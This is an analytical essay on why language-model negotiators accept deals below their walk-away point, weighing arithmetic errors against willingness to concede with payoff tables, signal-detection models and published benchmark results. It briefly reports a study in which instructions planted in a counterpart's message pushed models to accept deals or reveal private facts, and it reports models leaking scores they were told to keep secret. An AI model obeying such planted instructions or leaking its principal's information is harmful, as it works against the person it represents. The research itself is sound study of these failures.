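# Why language-model negotiators accept deals worse than no agreement: calculation errors or willingness to concede

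## How a deal can end up worse than walking away

A negotiation is a discussion in which two or more parties look for terms that each prefers to no agreement. Some negotiations settle only one number, usually a price, so whatever the buyer saves the seller loses. In a multi-issue negotiation, the parties settle several terms together. An employer and a job candidate, for example, may discuss salary, start date, location and bonus. Since they rarely rank these in the same order, each can give way on the terms that matter less to it and ask for something back on the others. To judge an offer, each party has to work out what the whole package is worth to it.

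Since 2023, researchers have had large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, negotiate in this way, mostly against other models and sometimes against people. Occasionally a model proposes or accepts a package that leaves its own side worse off than no deal would. The model may have got the package's value wrong, or it may have had the value right and given in anyway, and the final contract looks the same in both cases.

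### Payoff tables, scores and walk-away points

To tell a bad deal from a good one, an experimenter has to know what every possible deal is worth to each side. The usual method is to hand each party a private payoff table, a list of the points it gets for each option on each issue. Take an invented example, a company that is selling scanners to a hospital. Five issues are open, and the company's table looks like this:

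| Issue | Best option for the company | Middle option | Worst option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | list price: 32 | 10% discount: 14 | 20% discount: 0 |
| Delivery | 12 weeks: 17 | 8 weeks: 9 | 4 weeks: 0 |
| Warranty | 1 year: 20 | 2 years: 11 | 3 years: 0 |
| Staff training | none: 16 | 2 days: 10 | 5 days: 0 |
| Payment | on delivery: 15 | in 60 days: 8 | in 120 days: 0 |

A deal consists of one option per issue, and its score is the sum of the points for those options. If the hospital offers the middle option on everything, the company's score is 14 + 9 + 11 + 10 + 8 = 52. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule, written as U(d) = s₁(o₁) + s₂(o₂) + … + s_M(o_M), where M is the number of issues, oᵢ is the option chosen on issue i and sᵢ(oᵢ) is the number of points the party privately assigns to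 it. The issues do not interact, so two days of training add 10 points whatever the price. Real preferences are messier, but this simplification lets an ordinary program compute the exact value of any of the 243 possible deals in this example.

Whether a deal worth 52 points is good for the company depends on what it can get elsewhere. Negotiation teachers call a party's fallback if talks fail its BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Suppose a private clinic would take the same scanners on terms worth 57 points to the company. Then 57 is the company's walk-away point, the score it gets with no agreement, which researchers also call its threshold or reservation value. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests adapted from business-school exercises, defines a party's surplus as its score minus its BATNA value, here 52 − 57 = −5, and adds that a negotiator should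 not rationally accept a deal with a negative surplus. Such a deal is called below-threshold. A package worth exactly 57 is a borderline case. *PieArena* counts it as respecting the BATNA but excludes it from the set of mutually beneficial agreements, because a party with nothing to gain may reasonably prefer no agreement.

### How a language model plays

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which six parties negotiate over a coastal sports complex. The model playing the developer receives its scores for each issue in a text prompt. The entry for the government grant is "A1 (35), A2 (29), A3 (20), A4 (0)", and the other four issues have similar entries. Two separate lines further down set the developer's minimum acceptable score at 55 and its score for no deal at 55. These two scores usually match, but in one variant a party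 that wanted to sabotage the talks got more than 100 points if they broke down, which is more than any deal could give it.

For every new offer, the model itself has to find five numbers in a long prompt, add them and compare the total with 55. Abdelnabi and colleagues gave their models a scratchpad for this, which the other parties could not see. They also showed each model only the six most recent public messages of a 24-turn game, so it had to work from a partial record of who offered what.

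When the negotiation ends, an ordinary program reads the deal from the final message and looks up its true score. In *PieArena*, two sides exchange messages for up to six rounds, and then each submits the agreed terms in a fixed format. If the terms don't match, the program treats the talks as failed and gives each side the value of its best alternative to a deal (BATNA).

### Six ways to accept 52

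Suppose a language model negotiates for the scanner company, with the payoff table and the threshold of 57 in its prompt. The hospital makes its offer, which is actually worth 52, and the model accepts. This can happen in several ways.

| What happens | Score the model works with | Walk-away point the model works with |
|---|---|---|
| It adds the five numbers wrongly | 62 | 57 |
| It reads 17 for delivery instead of 9 | 60 | 57 |
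| It counts "no training" when the offer is two days | 58 | 57 |
| It compares 52 with 57 and judges that 52 is enough | 52 | 57 |
| It believes that no deal pays 0 | 52 | 0 |
| It knows that 52 falls short of 57 and accepts | 52 | 57 |

The units add up to 22, and a model that carries a 3 instead of a 2 gets 62 instead of 52. A model can also add correctly but misread the table. If it uses the 17 that the company gets for delivery in 12 weeks, when the hospital wants delivery in 8 weeks, which gives the company 9, the total comes to 60. A model can also lose track of the offer. If the hospital first agreed to do without training and has since asked for two days, a model still using the old version adds 14 + 9 + 11 + 16 + 8 and gets 58.

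Abdelnabi and colleagues found failed comparisons in transcripts of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, along with wrong totals and options matched to the wrong points.

A model can come to believe that no deal pays 0 without doing any arithmetic. People often describe a failed negotiation as coming away with nothing, and if a prompt gives a minimum score but omits what a breakdown pays, the model has to assume a value. If it assumes 0, accepting 52 is the right decision.

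The model gets something wrong in all of these cases. The totals of 62, 60 and 58 are calculation errors, in which the model has a wrong belief about the deal's score. ("Belief" here means whatever number the model's decision rests on, and implies nothing about an inner life.) The failed comparison and the imaginary 0 are errors of understanding, in which the model has the right score but misunderstands how it compares with the alternative. They are grouped with the calculation errors here because better information would remove them too.

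A model makes a dispositional concession when it accepts a deal that it correctly believes is below its threshold, for example 52 when it knows the threshold is 57. It might do so because it treats reaching agreement as the goal, or because it yields to a counterpart who keeps pushing. A correct total on the scratchpad does not by itself establish such a concession, because a model can also total the deal correctly and then make a mistake when comparing it with the threshold.

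Transcripts can be less tidy than the table. In one of Abdelnabi and colleagues' games, GPT-4 played the developer, added up a package to 49, noted that this was below its minimum of 55, and proposed the package anyway. But the developer's prompt also offered 10 extra points if every other party agreed, and the model apparently counted on them, since it then gave 59 as its expected total. In the same passage it called 49 its minimum acceptable score. The model added correctly, but it confused its threshold and apparently relied on unanimous agreement, so it would be a stretch to call this a willingness to concede.

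### When the prompt or the software is at fault

The prompt can also cause apparent concessions that have little to do with the model's arithmetic or inclinations. The prompts of Abdelnabi and colleagues include the sentence "You are very open to any compromise to achieve that" close to the lines about the threshold. Strictly, "that" means a deal above the threshold. The formal version also limits the party to deals that clear its threshold. Among these, the party looks for the deal with the highest weighted sum of its own score and its guesses at everyone else's, with its own weight no larger than anyone else's. A model that follows the general tone but accepts a deal below its threshold has still done roughly what the experimenters asked, so the bad deal doesn't show how the model would behave under a neutral prompt. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) reran the game with other models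 in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, and warn that the game's results may reflect how a model responds to a particular wording more than its underlying ability to negotiate.

The other source is the software that turns a conversation into a scored deal. Suppose the company's model correctly agrees to a package without training, worth 58, but the program picks up an earlier version of the terms from the same message. The record will show a deal at 52 that the model never made. García and colleagues could not extract a deal in 60% of their runs with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a very small model from Alibaba. The model put the word ANSWER between asterisks where the program expected a tag, left out the tag for the deal, or made up tags. These failures were visible, and García and colleagues counted the runs as failed. Faults that go unnoticed are more worrying. They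 also found a bug in the original code for analysing the games. After correcting it, they counted 77 acceptable deals out of 720 in the basic game, where Abdelnabi and colleagues had reported 55. A similar bug in the code that scores proposals would create false violations or hide real ones.

Larger models also make formatting errors. Zhu and colleagues found that only 68.3% of the final outputs of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, followed the required format exactly. The others often failed because the model had added explanations around otherwise correct terms. These errors don't necessarily distort scores, but they make the outcome rely more on code that repairs the outputs.

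García and colleagues point out that parties in the sports-complex game never cast their own votes. The program records a yes for a party whenever the deal reaches its minimum, so every below-threshold deal in those records is a proposal, not an acceptance. Proposing such a deal is weaker evidence of giving in than accepting one, since a party that proposes a poor deal mid-game may expect to keep bargaining, while accepting one ends the bargaining.

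### Why the cause matters

Anyone who wants a model to negotiate for them needs to know which cause is at work, because the remedies differ. A calculator fixes errors in addition, but if the model misreads the delivery date, the calculator will still return the wrong total of 60. A program that looks up the points for the options actually on offer and reports "52, below your minimum of 57" prevents both errors. The model may still believe that a breakdown is worth 0 points, which one plain sentence in the prompt can correct. None of this helps with a model that concedes knowingly, because it would accept the deal even with the right number in front of it. A hard rule that blocks every deal under 57 would prevent these deals in both cases, but a model inclined to give in could still concede down to 57 every time without triggering the rule.

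How to interpret published figures also depends on the cause, and researchers have interpreted them differently. Abdelnabi and colleagues report how often a model's proposals fall below its own threshold, and treat this as a measure of whether it calculates correctly. Zhu and colleagues report how often a final deal gives a side at least the value of its BATNA. They suggest that the shortfalls may come from a "deal-closing bias", a preference for agreement over holding out.

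Calculation errors could also explain the results of Zhu and colleagues. Four of the 13 models stayed at or above their BATNA less than 99% of the time: Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 (95.0%), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (97.5%), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (97.8%) and xAI's Grok-3 (98.0%). These four correctly reported their own payoff from the final agreement only 5.4% to 44.8% of the time. GPT-5 did so 99.6% of the time and never went below its BATNA.

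That pattern fits calculation errors at least as well as an urge to close a deal. It is not proof, since weaker models may be worse at everything, including holding out. GPT-4.1, the worst at reporting its payoff, got it right only 5.4% of the time but still stayed above its BATNA in nearly all its deals, presumably because most deals are far enough above the walk-away point that a wrong total does no harm. The payoff check also covers only multi-issue games, while the compliance figures include price haggling. Rates for models in general are probably worse, because Zhu and colleagues had already dropped any candidate that made a deal when no acceptable deal existed or went below its BATNA in a trial game.

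The rate of bad deals can't be used to measure willingness to compromise until calculation errors are excluded, because it counts both deals the model misjudged and deals it accepted knowing they were worse than no agreement. Errors can also hide a willingness to concede. A model that miscalculates the hospital's offer as 62 when it is worth 52 might well have accepted it knowing the true value, but because of the error it never has to make that choice.

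## What each cause predicts

One inequality covers both causes. Let U be the true score of an offer, T the walk-away point and e the language model's scoring error, so that the score it works with is U + e. The model accepts when

U + e ≥ T − m

where m is the concession margin, the number of points below its walk-away point that the model will knowingly go. For the scanner company T is 57, and the hospital's offer has a U of 52, so the model accepts whenever e and m add up to 5 or more. If it adds wrongly and gets 62, e is 10 and it needs no margin. If it knows the offer is worth 52, e is 0 and it accepts only with a margin of at least 5. Mixed cases exist too. A model that arrives at 55 and will go 2 points under accepts the offer, although neither the error nor the margin would have been enough alone, and I doubt anyone could say which of the two caused the deal.

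The inequality assumes the model knows T. A model that thinks a breakdown is worth 0 uses a T of 0, and to an observer this looks like a margin of 57 points.

Errors differ from offer to offer. The simplest assumption is that they follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of zero and a standard deviation σ, which measures their typical size. The chance that the model accepts an offer is then

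Φ((U − T + m) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. With σ = 5 and no margin, an offer 5 points short gets through with probability Φ(−1), about 16%. An offer 15 points short gets through with probability Φ(−3), about 0.1%.

### Why the acceptance rate is not enough

Suppose an experimenter knows only that a model accepts 16% of the offers that fall 5 points short. A model with σ = 5 and no margin would do that, but so would a more accurate model with σ = 2 and a margin of 3, or a very accurate one with σ = 1 and a margin of 4. Any pair with m = 5 − σ gives the same rate, so this one observation can't determine both σ and m.

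Economists face this problem when they study human choices. *Time Will Tell* (2018) notes that researchers cannot infer people's preferences from their choices without assumptions about the noise in those choices. Earlier experiments had suggested that people with lower cognitive ability are more averse to risk. In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* (2016), Andersson, Holm and colleagues tested a large sample of Danes, varying the choice tasks so that random choosing would look cautious in some and bold in others. Depending on the tasks, they could make the correlation positive or negative, and they concluded that people with higher ability choose less randomly, whatever their taste for risk. A language model that accepted half of all offers at random would similarly look too willing to concede in a game where most offers are bad and stubborn in a game where most are good.

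Offers of different quality help, because the three models above agree only at 5 points short:

| Offer, relative to the walk-away point | σ = 5, m = 0 | σ = 2, m = 3 | σ = 1, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points short | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5 points short | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 points short | 34% | 69% | 98% |
| 5 points above | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The steepness of each column gives σ, and the point where acceptance passes one half gives T − m. This is signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well an observer can tell two things apart (sensitivity) from how readily the observer says yes (the criterion). Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, fitted such curves to 44 open models, using questions such as whether to run a humidifier in a very dry room. Their opening example resembles the case here. On a test of when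 to call a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have nearly the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool even when it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it on most examples.

A cruder version needs only two rates. Let H be the share of acceptable offers that a model accepts and FA the share of below-threshold offers that it accepts, and let z be the inverse of Φ. Then sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and the criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas to models that refuse unsafe requests. Suppose two negotiating models both accept 22% of bad offers, so that counting only bad deals would not distinguish them. If the first accepts 95% of good offers, its d′ is 2.4 and its c is −0.4, so it tells offers apart well but leans towards accepting. If the second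 accepts only 60% of good offers, its d′ is 1.0 and its c is +0.3, so it leans towards rejecting and takes bad deals because it distinguishes them poorly from good ones.

Even the full curve cannot separate a wrong belief about an offer's value from a margin, so researchers also have to record the model's estimate of that value. If the model overstates every offer by 3 points on average, the curve shifts exactly as it would with a margin of 3. Dong and colleagues note that the criterion includes every bias in the response, such as a preference for one answer word. They asked some questions in reverse ("Is using the tool a mistake?") and found that for four of the 16 models they tested this way, three from the Qwen3.5 family and GLM-4-32B, the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for the word "No". A negotiating model could have a similar bias toward the word "accept".

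### Recording the score beside the decision

*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can be learned by measuring the same people in two ways. Experimenters can ask people to choose between two lotteries or to put a value on each, and the two methods often disagree. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that noise alone can produce a lot of disagreement, which many researchers had taken as evidence that people have no stable preferences. When they compared only group percentages, 80 to 90% of experiments were consistent with stable preferences. One of their two datasets held choices and valuations from the same people. Using those pairs, and assuming that both preferences and noise are normally distributed, they rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groups of data, a result that the group percentages were too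 weak a test to detect.

In a negotiation, the score the model states corresponds to the valuation, and its acceptance corresponds to the choice. A prompt can easily make the model state its score. The bargaining prompt in *MASTraceBench* (2026), a test of groups of cooperating models, requires the model, before every decision, to calculate its payoff from the current proposal, what share of its maximum that is, and what it could realistically get by rejecting. This instruction may also make the model more careful.

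With scores on record, the acceptance rate for below-threshold offers splits into two parts:

acceptance rate = q·a₁ + (1 − q)·a₀

q is the share of these offers that the model wrongly scores at or above its walk-away point, a₁ is its acceptance rate for those offers, and a₀ is its acceptance rate for the offers it scores below that point. An offer worth 40 that the model scores at 50 belongs in the second group, because 50 is still below the walk-away point of 57 and the error doesn't affect the decision.

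Suppose the scanner company's model receives 200 below-threshold offers. It mistakenly scores 30 of them above 57 and accepts 27 of those. It correctly scores the other 170 as too low and accepts 17 anyway. So q is 0.15, a₁ is 0.9 and a₀ is 0.1, which gives an overall acceptance rate of 0.135 + 0.085 = 0.22. Of the 44 bad deals, 27 (61%) come from miscalculation and 17 (39%) from knowing acceptance. A second model might overscore only 4 offers, accept all 4, and knowingly accept 40 of the remaining 196. It also accepts 22%, but miscalculation accounts for only 9% of its bad deals.

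If the 30 overscored offers are otherwise like the rest, a perfect calculator would reduce the first model's bad deals from 44 to about 20. Given their true scores, the model would still knowingly accept about 10% of those offers, which adds 3 bad deals to the 17 that a calculator wouldn't prevent.

The 17 also may not all be concessions, since the same group would include any cases where the model failed to compare the deal correctly with no deal, or wrongly assumed that no deal was worth zero. The record therefore also needs the walk-away point the model is using.

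Without these records, even a large experiment can't reveal much about causes. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over the quantity and price of a supply contract, with instructions never to accept a loss. In their main comparison, the weakest tier of models agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, the middle tier in 0.6% and the top tier in none. Liang and Xu say that such a contract may come from miscalculation, failure to check the constraint, or noncompliance. They label 109 of the 138 loss-making contracts "revenue miscalculation", meaning that the buyer paid more than its expected revenue, and the other 29 "cost miscalculation", meaning that the seller took less than its cost. A buyer that knowingly overpaid would therefore count as a revenue miscalculation.

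*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) points out that outcome measures cannot distinguish a model that uses what it knows about its partner from one that merely accommodates the partner. Its remedy is to extract the model's beliefs about the partner from its private reasoning, then check whether the next offer improves the model's own position.

### Where the two causes part ways

Most published records contain no stated scores, so it matters what else the two causes would leave behind.

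| What the experimenter looks at | Unbiased calculation error | Willingness to concede |
|---|---|---|
| Offers above the walk-away point | the model rejects some | the model accepts them |
| Offers further and further below it | acceptance fades out | acceptance continues to the margin, then stops |
| More issues in the package | more bad deals | no change |
| Pressure, appeals, deadlines | no change | more bad deals |

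The first row makes the clearest prediction in principle. An error that averages zero is as likely to make a good deal look bad as to make a bad deal look good, so with σ = 5 and no margin the model should reject 16% of offers that are 5 points above its walk-away point. Final outcomes mostly hide these rejections, because a model that turns down a good offer usually gets another one in the next round, while accepting a bad offer ends the negotiation. If the hospital makes six different offers, each 5 points short, and the errors are independent, the chance that the model accepts at least one is 1 − 0.84⁶, or about 65%. Final deals can therefore look one-sided even when the errors are balanced. Similarly, the "wrong deals" rate of Abdelnabi and colleagues counts the bad packages that a model proposes, but not the good packages that it underrates and never proposes.

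Clustering near the walk-away point is weaker evidence of calculation error than it first appears, because willingness to concede a small margin would also produce it. A model that keeps accepting offers 15 points short, or that accepts nearly everything down to some level and nothing below it, would count against pure error. The analysis also has to use the correct walk-away point. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, reran the game of Abdelnabi and colleagues and found that an evaluation script lowers the leading party's threshold by 10 points in every game, though the prompts offer those points only as a bonus for unanimity. For a developer with a minimum of 55, the script therefore counts deals worth 45 to 54 as acceptable, the same range where small errors and small margins show up.

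If each issue adds a row to the payoff table, and each row contributes an independent error of the same size, σ grows with the square root of the number of issues. A σ of 5 with five issues becomes 7.1 with ten, and the model then accepts an offer 5 points short 24% of the time instead of 16%. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) describes a similar effect within addition. If a sum contains n "close carries" (a kind of carry from one column to the next that models often get wrong) and the model fails at each with probability p, the chance of a correct answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. This formula matched the observed mistakes well for some models. If p is 2%, the model gets 90% of sums right when they contain five close carries and 67% when they contain twenty.

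However, designers of these games often cap the total at 100 points. If they spread those points over ten issues instead of five, each row carries half as many points, and misreading a row produces half the error. σ then falls to about 3.5, and the acceptance rate drops to 8%. An experimenter who adds issues therefore has to specify whether the points per issue change, because the predicted acceptance rate can rise or fall.

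Liang and Xu's results fit the idea that harder calculations produce more bad deals. Their sellers only had to check that the payment covered their costs, while their buyers had to estimate expected profit under uncertain demand, and buyers accepted loss-making contracts more often (5.1% against 1.4%). Buyers facing low demand, who have less room before a contract loses money, accepted such contracts more often than buyers facing high demand (6.3% against 3.9%). A fixed willingness to concede would also produce this second difference.

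If models accept bad deals because they are willing to concede, that willingness should show under pressure. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of models negotiate a job offer under a time limit. Some pairs were told the limit only at the start, while others were also told the remaining seconds at every turn. For GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the running countdown raised the odds that a model accepted an offer of a given value by a factor of 6.38. An extra 1,000 points in the offer doubled the odds, so the countdown had about the same effect as adding 2,650 points, in a game where the two sides' payoffs totaled about 19,500. The models did not write noticeably more or less reasoning per message, which makes a change in arithmetic an unlikely explanation.

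That is a large shift in readiness to accept, but most of it may be sensible. A model with a decent offer and 20 seconds left should take it. The result would be evidence of willingness to concede only if the countdown also led models to accept offers worth less than their outside option, and the odds ratio doesn't separate those offers from the rest. Shorter deadlines didn't make the models more willing to accept either, since they accepted more often with 360 seconds than with 240.

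*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) uses a design better suited to the question. A model bargains on a person's behalf in 252 situations, each repeated under seven tactics. Four of the tactics, including a false deadline and an invented legal cap, change what the other side says but not its schedule of concessions, so any difference in the result comes from the words. Across 17 open-weight models, the most effective pressure on average was an instruction planted in the other side's message, telling the model to accept or to reveal private facts. Following such an instruction isn't a calculation error, but I hesitate to call it a willingness to concede either.

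Pressure could also cause errors, for example by filling the conversation with distracting text. If a false deadline raises a₀ but not q, the model is conceding more, whereas a rise in q means it is making more arithmetic errors.

### Where the bell curve fails

The figure of 0.1% for an offer 15 points short assumes that scoring errors are normally distributed, and they probably aren't. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers. Most of the errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, and for sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of errors affected a single digit. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) traces most errors in adding three numbers to wrong carries and finds that the column totals are usually right. This suggests that a model adding up scores from a payoff table would get many totals right, some wrong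 by exactly 10, and few wrong by 3. It would then accept an offer 10 points short about as often as one 5 points short, and hardly ever accept one 11 points short.

Misreading a row can cause larger errors. Suppose the hospital gets the middle option on everything except training, where it gets all five days. This package is worth 14 + 9 + 11 + 0 + 8 = 42 to the scanner company, 15 points less than no agreement. If the model reads the price as list price, it counts 32 instead of 14 and gets a total of 60. If this happens in only 2% of cases, the model accepts the offer about fifteen times as often as under the bell curve. A few very bad deals therefore don't prove that the model is willing to concede, at least in a game where single rows carry many points.

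The smooth curve may not fit the decision either. Dong and colleagues found that models responded to whether an action would help, but no model said yes reliably more often to a very helpful action than to a slightly helpful one. Their questions contained no numbers, so this may not carry over to payoff tables. If it did, the formula would be wrong to predict that models accept bad deals less often as the deals get worse.

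Accepted deals are also a selected sample. Suppose every offer is worth 52, σ is 5 and the model has no margin. Its stated scores average 52 over all offers, but it accepts only the offers it scores at 57 or more, and those scores average nearly 60. Someone who studied only the accepted deals would see every total inflated, and might suspect a bias or a motive where there is neither. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, proved the general result for decision analysis: when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, they should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased.

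The scorable games include such a choice, because the prompts of Abdelnabi and colleagues ask a model for three candidate deals above its threshold and then have it select one. If all three are worth the same and the model takes the one it scores highest, that score will be about 4 points too high on average with σ = 5. Language models can lose value this way. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) put GPT-4o into auctions for an item worth the same to every bidder, where each saw only a noisy estimate of that value. The winner tends to be the bidder with the most inflated estimate, and winners lost money on average in every sealed-bid auction where they paid their own bid. They were under no pressure to close a deal. The remedy is to record the stated score for every offer, including the ones the model rejects.

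The hardest problem in splitting bad deals between miscalculation and concession is that a model might decide to accept first and then write down a total that fits. This is only a possibility, but it would inflate the share attributed to miscalculation, because each such total counts as one. If 10 of the 27 overscored acceptances in the example were of this kind, the shares would swap, with 39% of the bad deals due to miscalculation and 61% to concession.

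Honest calculation errors go both ways over the full set of offers. If a model instead adjusts its totals to justify accepting a deal, the adjustments should add overestimates only on offers it goes on to accept, probably placing them just above the walk-away point. An experimenter could also ask for the score in a separate conversation, with no decision to make, but a model may well score a deal correctly there and still make an honest error during the negotiation. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) collected sums that models had got wrong in the middle of longer answers, asked for the same sums alone, and found that the models did much better, though part of that gain would appear in any case because only the failed sums got a second try. It seems safer to keep the whole negotiation in front of the model and ask it only for the score.

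## Records of scorable negotiation games

Published records of negotiations between language models rarely include the scores the models stated, but they usually contain the true score of every package, so researchers can at least count the deals worse than no agreement. Two other groups have rerun and checked the counts from the sports-complex game of Abdelnabi and colleagues, which is adapted from a classroom exercise called HarborCo.

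In this game the developer negotiates with the ministry that pays the grant, an environmental group called the Green Alliance, a workers' union, the neighbouring cities and the city's governor. They must settle five issues with three to five options each, which gives 720 possible deals. The developer opens with its ideal deal, the six parties take four turns each in random order, and the developer then makes a final proposal. The proposal passes if it meets the minimum scores of at least five parties, including the developer and the ministry. Abdelnabi and colleagues played each setting 20 times, with models from 2023 and 2024 that are now well out of date.

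### Wrong deals, model by model

On its turn, a party either supports a package already proposed or suggests a new one. A program scores the package for that party and counts a wrong deal if the score is below the party's own minimum. Some wrong deals are therefore endorsements of another party's package, which is closer to accepting a deal than to proposing one, although the endorsement does not yet bind the party.

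| Model | Wrong deals | Messages that leaked scores | Games ending in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.4% | 0% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 2% | 60% |
| Llama 2 70B | 11% | 22% | 76% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 11% | 12% | 65% |
| Gemini Pro | 13% | 6% | 45% |
| Llama 2 13B | 16% | 14% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 | 19% | 25% | 20% |

The wrong-deal rate misses many calculation errors, although Abdelnabi and colleagues read it as a measure of calculation. In one GPT-3.5 scratchpad, the speaker scores the same package at 100 three times. Judging by the other parties it mentions, the speaker must be either the neighbouring cities, for whom the package is worth 64, or the Green Alliance, for whom it is worth 77. Each score is well above that party's minimum, so an error of at least 23 points is not counted as a wrong deal.

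The prompts forbid the parties to reveal their scores, and the model that broke this rule most often also had the most wrong deals. Since keeping scores secret requires no arithmetic, part of the ranking may reflect how well each model follows instructions in a long prompt. However, Gemini Pro leaked fairly little and still had 13% wrong deals.

The minimum is also one of those instructions, and it competes with the sentence that calls each party very open to compromise. Because no one compared the stated scores with the true ones, the rate cannot show how often a model followed that sentence instead of the minimum.

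### Taking steps out of the prompt

Abdelnabi and colleagues also ran an ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. With their full prompt, a party works through five steps on its scratchpad. It scores the deals in the recent history, guesses what the others want, drafts three candidate packages above its own minimum, selects one, and writes a plan for its next turn.

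| Model | Prompt | Wrong deals | Games ending in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | all steps | 19% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | without scoring earlier deals | 24% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5 | without guessing others' preferences | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | without drafting candidates | 26% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 | without planning | 21% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | no steps | 22% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | all steps | 0% | 15% |
| GPT-4 | without candidates | 1.5% | 45% |
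| GPT-4 | without candidates or scoring earlier deals | 1.4% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | no steps | 3.6% | 25% |

The differences in GPT-3.5's rate probably have more to do with how much structure the prompt gives the model, or with chance, than with addition. The rate rose from 19% to 24% when the prompt left out the step in which the model practised adding, which seems to support the arithmetic explanation. But it was higher still, at 27%, when the prompt left out the step about other parties' preferences, which contains no sums. With no steps at all, the rate was 22%, lower than with most of the partial prompts.

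GPT-4 behaved differently. Removing the scoring step did not change how often it made wrong deals, but the share of games that ended in agreement rose from 45% to 81%. If GPT-4 had reached those extra agreements by accepting less than its minimum, wrong deals should have become more common too. It seems to have conceded points that it could spare. One plausible explanation is that a party that has just totalled every recent offer focuses more on its own points and holds out for longer.

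GPT-4 apparently didn't need to be told to add up its score. In one game with a greedy counterpart, it played the developer. In its scratchpad, it scored a package at 44, noted that its minimum was 55, and asked for a larger grant and lower compensation until the total was exactly 55. In the case described earlier, where GPT-4 totalled 49 and went ahead anyway, Abdelnabi and colleagues write that compromising parties "may over-compromise". They therefore attribute their clearest example of a wrong deal to a willingness to give in, although they present the metric as a measure of calculation.

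### Which party, and when

The published rate pools all six parties, although their payoff tables are very different. The printed tables allow a count of how many of the 720 deals fall below each party's minimum:

| Party | Minimum score | Deals below it |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | 65 | 525 (73%) |
| Green Alliance | 50 | 400 (56%) |
| Developer | 55 | 366 (51%) |
| Neighbouring cities | 31 | 165 (23%) |

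A party that picked packages at random would therefore choose one worse than no agreement 73% of the time as the ministry and 23% of the time as the neighbouring cities. A single pooled figure doesn't show this difference between equally careless parties.

The Green Alliance is the most interesting case because its arithmetic is so simple. It scores points on only two issues, location and environmental impact. The middle options on these are worth 22 and 25 points, so the obvious compromise gives it 47, which is 3 short of its minimum. If wrong deals were common for the Green Alliance and mostly took this form, that would point to a habit of splitting the difference, or of not checking the total, much more than to bad addition. A breakdown by party would show whether this is so.

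Wrong deals also became more common with more players. Abdelnabi and colleagues dropped some parties but left the issues and payoff tables unchanged, so each sum stayed equally hard. GPT-3.5 went from 11% wrong deals with three parties to 16% with four and 19% with five or six. Mixtral went from 3% with three to 4% with four and 11% with six. If the original four Mixtral parties had stayed at 4%, the two added parties would have needed a rate of about 25% to raise the average to 11%, assuming that everyone spoke equally often. Either the added parties have harder tables or the same parties propose worse deals when there are more parties to satisfy. The second would suggest concession, though extra parties also add packages to the conversation that the models could confuse with one another.

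The timing of violations doesn't settle the question either. In a mixed game, GPT-3.5 played the developer against five GPT-4 parties, and its proposals below its own minimum of 55 points came mostly towards the end. Agreements fell from 81% to 50%, since a final proposal below that minimum fails. The late violations could reflect a growing willingness to concede as time runs out, but scoring errors could produce the same pattern. The developer starts from a package worth 100 and gives up points as it goes, so its proposals only come close enough to 55 for a modest scoring error to matter near the end.

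### Two groups rerun the game

García and colleagues repeated the ablation with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and got a much cleaner result than the original. They had to rebuild the prompts because the originals weren't available. In their reconstruction, removing the scoring step also removes the instructions to show intermediate calculations, match each option with its points and add up the points.

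| Prompt for GPT-4o mini | Instruction to add up scores | Wrong deals | Games ending in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| all steps | yes | 2.71% | 70% |
| without candidates | yes | 1.92% | 70% |
| without candidates or planning | yes | 1.92% | 70% |
| without candidates or scoring | no | 11.15% | 80% |
| without candidates, scoring or preferences | no | 10.77% | 70% |
| no steps | no | 8.85% | 30% |

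The three prompts with the instruction gave rates between 1.9% and 2.7%, and the three without it gave rates between 8.9% and 11.2%. All six include the same guidelines about flexibility, common ground and reaching an agreement "as long as your minimum score is met", so encouragement to compromise can't explain the gap. This is the best evidence in the benchmark's records that many wrong deals happen because models don't calculate.

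These percentages come from small counts, though. They are consistent with 26 packages a game (the opening, 24 turns and the final proposal), or 260 over ten games, so 1.92% is 5 wrong packages and 11.15% is 29. Parties often repeat their own packages from turn to turn, so the 29 may include only a few distinct ones.

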